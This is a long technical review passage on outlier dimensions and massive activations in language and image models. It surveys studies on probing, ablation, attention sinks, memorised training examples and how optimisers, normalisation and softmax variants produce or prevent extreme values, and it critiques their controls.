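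Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, built a probe that uses only one dimension. They fine-tuned eight language models (BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia), continuing each model's training on labelled examples for five tasks with two possible answers. They called a dimension of the last layer's vector for a whole sentence an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average.

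The probe reads only the dimension with the highest variance, *ρ*:

$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_\rho>\mu_\rho+\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers estimated the mean μ*ρ* from 500 training sentences. They tried every ε from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, with the inequality in either direction, and kept the combination that worked best on the training data. The table gives its accuracy on validation data, averaged over four training runs.

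| Task | GPT-2, full vector | GPT-2, one dimension | BERT, full vector | BERT, one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 91.77% | 91.69% | 91.86% | 77.58% |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 87.80% | 85.90% | 90.11% | 69.69% |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 61.64% | 59.74% | 61.01% | 55.60% |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 78.92% | 74.08% | 84.80% | 76.04% |
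| QQP: are two questions equivalent? | 89.38% | 86.91% | 90.13% | 68.27% |

In GPT-2, a single number out of 768 predicts the sentiment of film reviews almost as well as the whole vector. By the inequality above, it carries at least 0.59 bits about the sentiment. For BERT's highest-variance dimension on QNLI, the inequality guarantees only about 0.11 bits. But BERT's fifth-largest outlier dimension does only about half a point worse than the whole vector on that task, so BERT stores the answer in a different outlier dimension.

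These results show that an outlier dimension can carry information about a label, so not all such dimensions are constant. They are much weaker evidence about the original, pre-trained models, because Rudman and colleagues applied the rule only to fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning trains a network to separate the two answers in its last layer, so one would expect to find the answer there afterwards. Applying the rule to the same models before fine-tuning would show whether their outlier dimensions already contained the answer.

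Rudman and colleagues also applied the rule to each dimension and found that accuracy rose strongly with variance in most models and tasks. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because encoding the label in a dimension increases its variance and can make it an outlier. Suppose every dimension has a variance of 1, and fine-tuning shifts one of them so that it averages +2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones. A threshold at zero then classifies 97.7% of reviews correctly, and the dimension's total variance rises to 1 + 2² = 5, about five times the average.

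Something like this probably happened in BERT, where the average variance of the top dimension rose from 0.10 to 4.87 during fine-tuning. But it doesn't explain every case. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning added label information to dimensions that were already outliers. In Pythia-160M, the top variance fell from 32.71 to 9.85, yet the single dimension still did well on three of the five tasks.

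The search may also favour dimensions with high variance, because its thresholds are 0.5 apart in every dimension. If a dimension has a standard deviation of 0.2, only the threshold at the mean lies within two standard deviations of it. The rule is therefore less likely to find a good cut-off in such a dimension, especially when one answer is much more common than the other.

### Controls for a probe

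A probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. On MRPC, always giving the more common answer scores 68.38%. The one-dimension rule for Pythia-70M scored 68.75%, so the dimension provided almost no useful information, even though the rule's score was close to the full model's 70.71%.

To show that outlier dimensions are special, researchers also need to run the same probe on random dimensions, which Rudman and colleagues covered by testing every dimension. Where variance and accuracy rise together, comparing outliers with dimensions that have similar variance but different origins is more revealing. For example, researchers can compare outliers that existed before fine-tuning with those that fine-tuning created.

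Searching many dimensions also produces good scores by luck. If 768 dimensions carried no information and each produced independent random guesses on 277 balanced examples, the size of RTE's validation set, the best would typically score about 60%. BERT's best single dimension on RTE scored 61.7%, and the full model scored 61.0%. If Rudman and colleagues picked the best dimension by its validation score, chance could account for most of that result.

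A shuffled-label control measures this effect directly. The researcher assigns the labels to the inputs at random, repeats the entire search and records the best score, then does this many times. The real score should lie well above the shuffled ones. Rudman and colleagues did not run this control. Their best single dimension beat the full vector in seven cases, five of them on RTE, which has the smallest validation set. The other two came from Pythia-410M, whose reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/128 apart from rounding. This suggests that they were computed on only 128 examples. If so, the single dimension classified three more examples correctly than the full vector in one case and five more in the other.

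Held-out data protects against dimensions that look informative by chance only if researchers choose both the dimension and the threshold before they look at the test examples. In studies of tokens, all tokens from the same text should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise a probe can succeed by recognising a text from its training data.

The last control is a causal test, which is needed because a probe can find information in an activation even if the network doesn't use it. Rudman and colleagues suggest that the value of a single outlier dimension drives the model's decisions, but their experiment can't establish this, because many other dimensions also encode the answer. A direct test would be to swap the value of *ρ* between a positive and a negative review, leave the other 767 coordinates unchanged and check whether the model's answers change.

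### Word frequency

In models that have not been fine-tuned, outlier dimensions correlate most clearly with word frequency. Puccetti and colleagues measured how strongly the values in a dimension correlate with how often each input token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher for BERT-base's two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381, than for random dimensions.

This correlation doesn't reliably predict where the network depends on a dimension. For dimension 381, the correlation peaks around layers 4 to 6, where disabling the dimension also does the most damage. For dimension 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers, but disabling the dimension does the most damage near the end of the network.

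A correlation could also arise because frequent tokens have other things in common, such as many being punctuation marks or sentence separators. Puccetti and colleagues therefore trained three smaller BERT models with the same initial weights on differently prepared text. They tested each on the sentence-pair task MNLI and then disabled its outlier dimensions one at a time.

| Training text | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier dimension |
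|---|---|---|
| A separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About ten times fewer separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| A separator after every sentence, many frequent tokens replaced by random rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Making word frequencies more even almost removed the network's dependence on any one dimension. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the frequencies directly. But random replacement also destroys grammar and meaning, and the third model performed worse overall, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge may partly explain the smaller drop. Each condition also had only one training run.

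Puccetti and colleagues studied how often the input tokens occur, whereas Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the words that a model predicts. They ran eight newer language models, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, on 50,000 text fragments to predict the next token. They counted a dimension of the last layer as an outlier if its median activation was among the largest 1% of all values in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such dimensions, out of several thousand.

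The last layer makes the causal analysis unusually clean. To score a candidate token *t*, the model multiplies each coordinate *h*ⱼ of its final vector by a fixed weight *U*ₜⱼ and adds the products. The score, or logit, therefore splits exactly into a contribution from the set *O* of outlier dimensions and a contribution from the rest:

$$\text{logit}_t=\sum_{j\in O}h_jU_{tj}+\sum_{j\notin O}h_jU_{tj}$$

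In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 outlier dimensions to zero lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1% in any model. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions and zeroed the other 5,084, Pythia-12B predicted just 195 different tokens, and chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments. It was still right 4.7% of the time because "the" and "a" are so common. When they kept 36 random dimensions instead, accuracy was below 0.1%.

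A model with such a preference must still be able to predict rarer words. Its outlier dimensions might lower the logit of "the" whenever another word fits better, in which case their values would carry information about the context. Or they might always raise it, with the other dimensions overriding them when necessary. Macocco and colleagues examined fragments after which Pythia-12B predicts "States". The outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as when the model does predict "the". This multiplies the odds of "the" by about 150, but the other dimensions favoured "States" even more strongly.

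The outlier dimensions thus act mostly as a default that favours frequent words. This default reflects the training data, in which some words are far more common than others, but carries very little information about the current text. The values aren't perfectly constant, since several individual outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B correlate with the frequency of the predicted word. The split of the logits is stronger evidence than the ablation, because the ablation's random control isn't matched in size.

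Only five of the eight models follow this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions nearly cancel out, and zeroing them lowers accuracy by less than half a point. Zeroing them in StableLM-12B lowers accuracy by 19 points, but the model then predicts fewer distinct tokens, 1,821 instead of 8,029.

BERT showed the opposite pattern. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled its outlier dimensions, the model predicted frequent words more often and rare words less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the type of model and the definition of an outlier. The location of the edit could also matter, because Puccetti and colleagues disabled the dimensions in every layer, which may have destroyed much of the information about the context. A model that has little information about the context does best by predicting common words, and BERT can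 still rely on the learned bias for each word in its output layer. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### Massive values in queries and keys

Extreme values also occur in the queries and keys of attention heads. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) argue that these values matter much more for using information in the prompt than for recalling facts from training.

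The researchers call a dimension in a head massive if its root sum of squares over all tokens exceeds five times the head's average. Such dimensions appear from the first layer onwards in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other models with rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. They found no such concentration in the values that attention averages, or in models without rotary encoding, such as GPT-2 and OPT.

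An experiment tested what the massive values do by replacing the largest entry of each query and key with the average of all the numbers in the same table of queries or keys. It changed these entries only while the model read the prompt, not while it wrote its answer. As a control, it replaced the smallest entries in the same way. The table shows some of the results for Llama3-8B.

| Task | Intact | Largest entries replaced | Smallest entries replaced |
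|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| Find a six-digit number in filler text | 100% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Is a film review positive? | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
| Facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Facts about sport | 95.0% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| Facts about art | 93.5% | 64.0% | 93.0% |

The striking contrast between the two groups is hard to interpret because guessing affects them differently. The questions about sport and art have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gives about 50% if both answers are equally common. Accuracy on art fell from 43.5 points above that level to 14, a loss of two-thirds of the margin. Judging film reviews is also a choice between two answers, but accuracy fell to 11%, far below guessing, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Jin and colleagues also report that its output on this task became very repetitive.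 The edit therefore did more than remove information about the review.

The control is also weak because replacing a large coordinate changes the attention score far more than replacing a small one, whatever either of them represents. The score is a sum of products, one for each coordinate of the query and key. If a head has 128 coordinates and 127 of them are around 1 in magnitude with random signs, their products add up to roughly ±11. If the remaining coordinate is 10 in both the query and the key, it alone adds 100. A fairer control would change several ordinary coordinates until the scores had moved by the same amount.

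Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so if the massive coordinate added 100 to every token's score, removing it would not change the attention weights. The damage from the edit therefore means either that the coordinate's contribution differs between tokens or that the edit created such differences, which it could have done because it selects the largest entry separately for each token. The contribution might differ only between the attention sink and all other tokens, in which case the values could be functional constants.

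Replacing each massive value with *its own* average over many texts would help to decide this. Like Raman and colleagues, Jin and colleagues instead used the average of the whole table, which did almost as much damage as zeroing. Accuracy on the maths problems was 4.0% with the average and 1.6% with zeros.

In their most interesting test, they added a false statement to the prompt, for example that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, and then asked whether New York was still in the United States. Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were right about half the time when intact, and more often when their massive values were replaced. General damage can't easily explain an improvement, so this supports the claim that the edit weakens the influence of the prompt. But it doesn't show that the massive values themselves encode the prompt, because any edit that makes it harder to attend to the false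 statement while leaving the question readable would have the same effect.

### Traces of memorised training examples

An activation may also show whether the network has memorised a particular training example. The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduces certain training images almost exactly when given the right prompt, whatever random noise it starts from. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) used unusual activations to find the neurons responsible.

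They recorded each neuron's average activation μ and standard deviation σ on ordinary prompts. For a memorised prompt *y*, they then computed how far the neuron's activation *a*(*y*) deviates from its usual level:

$$z(y)=\frac{a(y)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A neuron that is always large therefore doesn't stand out. The researchers searched the layers where the text prompt enters the image generator. They switched off all neurons with |*z*| above 5, then lowered the threshold in steps of 0.25 and added the most active neurons in each layer to the set, until the model stopped converging on the same image. They then switched neurons back on, first by layer and then one by one, and dropped from the set those that made no difference.

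For prompts that reproduce a training image exactly, the search by Hintersdorf and colleagues narrowed the candidates to a median of four neurons. Switching these off lowered the similarity between the generated and original images from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. The new images still matched their prompts. Hintersdorf and colleagues used different random noise for the search and for these measurements. They also ran the search on 500 prompts that the model had not memorised, and it found no neurons for most of them.

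This is good evidence that a few unusual activations help to trigger the copying. But an unusual activation alone was a poor guide, because most of the candidates (a median of 26.5 before the final step of the search) were unnecessary. The random neurons were also a weak control because their activations weren't comparable.

The remaining neurons don't contain the images either. One responds to people and another to podcast covers, and together they account for 17% of the exactly memorised prompts. A neuron that responds to podcast covers in general can't specify a particular cover. Hintersdorf and colleagues likewise conclude that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out.

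Memorisation can also show up as an unusually small activation. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers and gave it wrong answers for 5% of the training examples. The model first learned to add correctly, even on the examples with wrong answers, and only later memorised the errors. The researchers could therefore compare a neuron's activation on the same sum before and after memorisation.

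One of the memorised errors was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, where the correct answer is 7564. To find the neurons behind it, Du and colleagues replaced the final model's activations, one at a time, with their values from the earlier version. The neuron with the largest effect is normally active for sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. For this sum, its activation had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. Any threshold for large activations would have missed it, because 0.18 is unusual only in comparison with the neuron's activations for similar sums.

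Du and colleagues then replaced the activations of whole layers. In the later layers, restoring the earlier values removed most of the memorised errors but hardly affected sums outside the training data. They also substituted activations from a random example with a wrong answer to measure how much each layer mattered in general, and found that the early layers mattered little. These experiments support a causal role for the changed activations, though only in a four-layer model trained on a single task.

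A single very large activation may have little to do with memorised labels, even if it appears while the network is learning them. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained ten-class image classifiers with wrong labels on 30% of the training images. Their largest network showed double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises as the network fits the wrong labels, and then falls again. Around the start of the second fall, the activation of one neuron in the second layer began to grow far larger than the rest.

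This neuron's activation was large for images of every class, so a large value doesn't identify the class. But when Kubo and colleagues grouped the mislabelled images by what they actually show, the average activation differed between groups, and the averages were similar to those for correctly labelled images and new test images. When they grouped the same images by their wrong labels, the averages were almost identical across groups. The activation therefore carries some information about the image, but apparently not about the memorised label.

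Kubo and colleagues propose that the neuron compresses the input and so helps the network generalise. The timing fits this explanation, but two smaller networks also developed such activations without showing double descent. The activation could also differ between classes simply because images of some classes are brighter on average. Comparing images of equal brightness would test this, and replacing the activation with its overall average would show whether the network uses the differences between classes.

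## What produces the outliers, and can a network be trained without them?

Ablations and probes study a network that has already been trained. To find out where its outliers come from, researchers trace an extreme value back to the weights that produce it, which explains how the network computes it. They then train new networks with one factor changed to test whether the outliers can be avoided.

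### From a feed-forward block to an attention sink

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models. LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, half of them attention and half feed-forward. The fourth, which is the feed-forward block of layer 2, writes the extreme values, and the 62nd, the feed-forward block of layer 31, cancels them. A feed-forward block in these models computes

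$$F(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde{\mathbf{h}})\odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde{\mathbf{h}})\big)$$

Here **h̃** is the token's vector after RMSNorm. *W*_gate and *W*_up each turn it into a longer vector, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, and *W*_down turns the product into the block's output. SiLU(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged (5 becomes 4.97) and brings large negative ones close to zero (−5 becomes −0.03).

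For tokens that are about to receive massive activations, the researchers found that SiLU changes very little, so one can leave it out. Each entry of the product is then one linear function of **h̃** times another, and the output in coordinate *k* is a quadratic form:

$$F(\tilde{\mathbf{h}})_k \approx \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\top}U_k\tilde{\mathbf{h}},\qquad U_k=\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\,W_{\text{up}}^{(i)\top}$$

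The sum runs over the entries *i* of the longer vector. *W*_gate^(*i*) and *W*_up^(*i*) are the rows of weights that produce entry *i*, and the number *W*_down^(*k*,*i*) is the weight from entry *i* to coordinate *k*. Only the symmetric part of *U*ₖ affects the result. For the massive coordinates, this symmetric part has one eigenvalue λ⋆ far larger than the others. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the factor.) If **s**⋆ is the matching eigenvector, with length 1, then

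$$F(\tilde{\mathbf{h}})_k \approx \lambda_\star(\mathbf{s}_\star^{\top}\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2=\lambda_\star\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

where θ is the angle between **h̃** and **s**⋆, and *d* is the width of the model. (The paper prints the last step as λ⋆√*d* cos θ, but the square has to stay because **h̃** has length √*d*.)

Squaring makes the block very selective. Suppose λ⋆ is 1 and *d* is 4,096. A token whose vector has a cosine of 0.8 with **s**⋆ receives 2,621 in coordinate *k*. A token whose vector points in a random direction receives about 1, because cos²θ averages 1/4,096.

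In LLaMA2-7B, the massive coordinates have nearly the same **s**⋆ and differ mainly in λ⋆, so they become large together and in an almost fixed ratio. At the first token, for example, two of them reach 2,622 and −1,547.

The first token points towards **s**⋆ because it can attend only to itself. Softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever its score, so attention just multiplies its vector by a matrix that is the same for every text. In early layers, this matrix turns the vector towards **s**⋆. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Full stops and line breaks attend mainly to themselves in early layers, so they go through almost the same steps.

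Later blocks add 100 to 1,000 times less to these coordinates, so the values persist until the 62nd block. In between, RMSNorm leaves the token with almost nothing but its massive coordinates, so its key in each attention head is nearly constant too:

$$\mathbf{k}\approx\sum_{i\in C}\tilde{h}_i\,W_K^{(i)}$$

*C* is the set of massive coordinates, and *W*_K^(*i*) is the row of the key matrix that coordinate *i* multiplies. With two massive coordinates, all these keys lie in one plane. The token acts as a sink for a head if the queries of ordinary tokens match this fixed key better than they match ordinary keys.

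This last step has the weakest evidence. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with t-SNE plots of one sink head and one other head. t-SNE distorts distances when it projects high-dimensional points into two dimensions, whereas attention depends on dot products between vectors.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, independently found a similar sequence in Qwen3-4B. At layer 7, the learned factors of RMSNorm enlarge the first token's vector more than the others, and the feed-forward block then enlarges it much further. After that, its direction hardly changes between layers or texts. Shi and colleagues count RMSNorm as a second cause, while Sun and colleagues multiply its learned factors into *W*_gate and *W*_up, so the two accounts divide the same computation differently. The "single layer" in the title doesn't hold for every model, since two feed-forward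 blocks produce the massive activations in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Retraining with one change at a time

The mechanism that produces outliers in a trained network need not be their underlying cause, because a network trained without it might develop another. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights from scratch, normally on 100 billion tokens, and changed one setting at a time. They counted an attention head as a sink head if, in texts of 64 tokens, it gave on average more than 30% of its attention to some token in the first half.

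| Change | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Older feed-forward blocks (GELU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, depending on the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
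| A gate on each head, fixed after training | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss counted only from about the 1,000th token | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The table gives one figure per setting, so a difference of 0.1 in perplexity may be noise.

A network can produce large values without the quadratic amplifier, though the amplifier is an efficient way to do it. GELU blocks, which don't multiply two vectors together, lead to almost the same maximum. The model with only attention blocks reaches 637 by adding smaller contributions over many layers.

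### Where the normalisation sits

Pre-norm, which applies RMSNorm at the input of each block, lets a block add numbers of any size to the residual stream. A second RMSNorm at the block's output limits their size. If we ignore its learned factors, each block could change a coordinate by at most √4,096 = 64, so reaching 520 would take at least nine blocks. When Sun and colleagues also applied the input normalisation only to queries and keys, the largest activation fell to 92 and perplexity was 10.0.

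DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't shrink the others and thereby turn a token into a near-constant vector. The model with DynamicTanh still had more sink heads than the standard one. Heads can therefore form sinks through some mechanism that doesn't require massive activations.

These changes don't guarantee small activations. Google's Gemma 3 models normalise the input and output of each block, as well as the queries and keys, yet the largest activation in Gemma3-27B-it is 696,320. Learned factors in the output normalisation can scale activations back up.

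The last row of the table suggests that large values can also exist with few sinks. The largest activation rose tenfold when the loss ignored early tokens, while the share of sink heads fell from 46% to 13%. However, Sun and colleagues measured sinks only in the first 64 tokens of a text, where training had never required this model to predict anything. The model may have more sinks in longer texts.

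### Softmax and the need to attend to something

If massive activations exist because they let attention heads put unneeded attention where it does no harm, they should disappear once the heads have another way to output zero or a constant.

The team that introduced the term "massive activations" tested this with small GPT-2 models. They gave each head a learned key **k**′ and a learned value **v**′ that belong to no token:

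$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\;\mathbf{k}']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ \mathbf{v}'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and *d* is here the width of the head. The head can now put its spare attention on **k**′ and add a multiple of **v**′ to its output. This model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 but had no massive activations, and its largest values grew gradually from layer to layer. A third model, with a special sink token in front of every text, also performed as well but kept its massive activations. This difference makes sense because a sink token's key and value are still computed from the residual stream, whereas **k**′ and **v**′ are weights of the head itself.

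*From Attention to Activation* tests a simpler change called softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator:

$$A_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Softmax-1 has the same effect as adding an extra token with a score of 0 and a value of zero. If all the other scores are very negative, the head's output is close to zero. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million weights and standard softmax, the first token received the most attention in 53% of cases, counting every head at every token. With softmax-1, this fell to 2%, and perplexity was 22.7 instead of 22.9.

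With softmax-1, the largest activation at the first token, averaged over layers, fell from 7,018 to 1,134. At other tokens it barely changed, from 1,015 to 968. Softmax-1 therefore removed most of the difference between the first token and the others, but left outlier dimensions that are large at every token. A Llama-style model of the same size showed the same pattern. The two kinds of outlier seem to have partly different causes, and a study that reports only one maximum per model would not distinguish them.

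The paper also shows why the first token usually becomes the sink. When the first ten tokens of each text could attend to one another in both directions, attention in one model concentrated on the fifth token instead.

Gates give similar results. In Sun and colleagues' most effective versions, the network multiplies each head's output, or each channel of it, by a number computed from the current token's vector, so it can switch a head off for one token and on for the next. These per-head gates cut the largest activation to 186. It was 1,884 with gates that had the same setting for every input, 1,755 with gates that depended only on the token's position, and 1,966 with gates that depended only on its initial embedding. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks serve as improvised gates that respond to context.

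Many newer models combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which has no softmax over earlier tokens and stores the past in a memory of fixed size. These models offer another test of whether softmax produces the outliers. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that the values at the sink token peak just before each layer of ordinary attention. In models where one layer in twelve used ordinary attention, this happened in at least 99.4% of cases.

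That figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks, since a value that grew from layer to layer would also be largest at the end of each stretch. The researchers therefore trained models of 340 million weights with a single ordinary attention layer at an early, middle or late position. The peak moved with the layer, which is good evidence that ordinary attention causes it, rather than depth alone.

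When Su and colleagues added gates to the ordinary attention layers, the peaks became much smaller, but a weak one remained throughout training. Released Qwen3.5 models, which have such gates, show peaks in the same places. Some of these peaks may be too small to count as massive activations, because Su and colleagues tracked the largest value at the sink token without requiring a minimum size.

### Adam

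Softmax and pre-norm could explain why a token needs a large vector, but not why outliers align with the coordinate axes, since the vector could point in any direction. After the rotation experiments of 2023, Adam was the main suspected cause of this alignment. Two researchers later trained a transformer with 12 million weights on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, whose steps don't depend on the choice of axes. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0, the Gaussian value, with SGD. The two models reached the same loss, though Adam took about one-sixteenth as many steps.

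*From Attention to Activation* introduces OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's speed but scales the coordinates separately along random directions unrelated to the network's own axes. For each group of weights, it draws a random rotation *Q* and keeps it fixed. At every step it rotates the gradient **g** to *Q***g**, computes the usual Adam step from that, and rotates the step back with *Q*ᵀ.

The paper compares optimisers in GPT-2 models with 130 million weights. "Factors" in the table means the learned factors in each RMSNorm, which has either one factor for the whole vector or one per coordinate.

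| Optimiser | Factors | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One | Softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| Adam | One per coordinate | Softmax-1 | 26.6 | 230 | 629 |
| SGD with momentum | One | Softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| OrthoAdam | One | Softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |
| OrthoAdam | One | Standard | 27.3 | 323 | 726 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Softmax-1 | 26.7 | 381 | 737 |

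SGD had eight times as many training steps as the others, so its lower perplexity doesn't make it the better optimiser.

OrthoAdam removed the outliers only when combined with softmax-1 and a single scaling factor shared by all coordinates. With a separate factor for each coordinate, kurtosis was higher than with ordinary Adam. Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes is therefore only part of the explanation. Separate factors also make the network treat its coordinates differently, and apparently either source of asymmetry is enough to produce outliers. It is less clear why standard softmax brings them back, since it doesn't favour any axis of the residual stream.

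The full combination also worked in a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion weights. The largest activation at the first token fell from 56,798 to 182 and kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1, while perplexity stayed at about 13.4. The new maximum and kurtosis imply that a typical coordinate is in the tens, so the whole vector is still fairly large, but no single coordinate dominates it.

### How outliers grow during training

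In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) investigated what limits the size of the outliers. They trained small language models, mainly one with 51 million weights, and analysed checkpoints saved during the training of the larger Pythia models. Because small models rarely reach the threshold of 100, they studied the sink token's largest coordinate in the layer where that coordinate stood out most.

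AdamW, the usual version of Adam, also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, a rule known as weight decay. Let **w** be the weights that write to one coordinate, **g̃** the gradient after Adam's rescaling, η the step size and λ the decay coefficient (unrelated to the eigenvalue λ⋆). Each step changes **w** to **w** − η(**g̃** + λ**w**), and for small steps **w** gets longer if

$$\tilde{G}=\frac{-\langle\mathbf{w},\tilde{\mathbf{g}}\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}>\lambda$$

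The numerator measures how strongly the update pushes **w** in the direction **w** already points. Growth stops once this push, relative to the size of **w**, falls to λ. If *G̃* decreases as *c*/*m*², where *m* is the size of the activation and *c* is a constant, the activation peaks at *m* = √(*c*/λ), so quadrupling the weight decay halves the peak.

When McClendon and colleagues varied λ, the peak changed roughly in this way. But they chose the 1/*m*² rule to match those measurements, so the agreement isn't an independent test of the rule. The model also explains only the rise and the peak. At their normal setting, the activation later shrank while the length of the weights that write to it kept growing, from 10.8 to 11.5, and the researchers don't know why.

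A more direct test of weight decay continued training from a point near the peak. With weight decay, the median activation fell by 11% at a constant learning rate, and without it the median kept rising. The largest activation was noisier, and with weight decay it levelled off instead of falling.

The results from Sun and colleagues' larger models are consistent with this. Switching off weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, and training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion roughly halved it, to 1,848.

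Adam's rescaling also helps large coordinates stay large despite weight decay. In Pythia-410M, the push from the raw gradient was about 0.0001, a hundredth of the decay coefficient of 0.01. Rescaling amplifies small but persistent gradients, and it raised the push on the large coordinates above 0.01, while the push on random coordinates stayed near zero.

Chance seems to determine which coordinates become large. Three copies of Pythia-410M, trained with different random seeds, had no coordinates in common among their three largest. The index of a massive dimension, such as 1415 in LLaMA2-7B, is therefore unlikely to mean anything in itself. In one run, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the top three after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

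McClendon and colleagues also set the weights that write the largest coordinate to zero in the 51-million-weight model, and the coordinate grew back when training resumed. When they doubled these weights during the declining phase, further training removed 73% of the excess. It removed 71% when they instead enlarged the top 16 coordinates together so that the token's vector grew by the same amount. Training thus seems to regulate the length of the whole vector more than any single coordinate.

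Gradients may explain why the sink's vector grows long. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients accumulate there. RMSNorm divides the gradient it passes back by the vector's root-mean-square, so a longer vector makes that gradient smaller. Removing individual large coordinates changed the gradient as expected from this rule, but the rule follows from the formula for RMSNorm and would hold even if outliers grew for another reason. McClendon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that provides stronger evidence. In that experiment, a change that reduced the gradients through the attention values suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

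### Ledger Residuals

Another possible cause is that the residual stream has two jobs. Blocks use it as working memory, and the model also reads its final prediction from it. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* describes an architecture called Ledger Residuals that separates the two. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream *D*. A gate *c* between 0 and 1 then adds a transformed copy of *D* to a protected stream *C*:

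$$C_{\ell}=C_{\ell-1}+c_{\ell}\,P(D_{\ell})$$

No block can erase anything from *C*, and by the end of training the model predicts from *C* alone. If outliers existed only because one stream served both functions, *C* should have none.

The table shows results for models with 290 million weights. The outlier ratio is the largest average magnitude of any dimension divided by that of the median dimension. Start-token concentration is the magnitude of the leading dimension at the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens. Persistence is the share of layers in which the same dimension is largest.

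| Stream | Outlier ratio | Start-token concentration | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Standard model with QK-normalisation | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Ledger, scratch stream *D* | 17.8 | 2.63 | 0.50 |
| Ledger, protected stream *C* | 7.0 | 3.36 | 0.58 |
| Ledger, *C* with a stronger penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 | 0.96 |

QK-normalisation, which rescales queries and keys, reduced the ratio about as much as the new architecture did. All the models had perplexities between 55.4 and 57.7. In the 160-million-weight version, *C* also had an outlier, with a ratio of 13 and a start-token concentration of 3.04.

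The standard model has no start-token outlier. Its concentration of 1.01 means that its leading dimension is about as large at the first token as elsewhere, so that dimension is an outlier dimension in the terminology used here. This contradicts the paper's premise that the model with the protected stream rebuilt the familiar start-token outlier there, from which the paper concludes that the outlier probably has a function.

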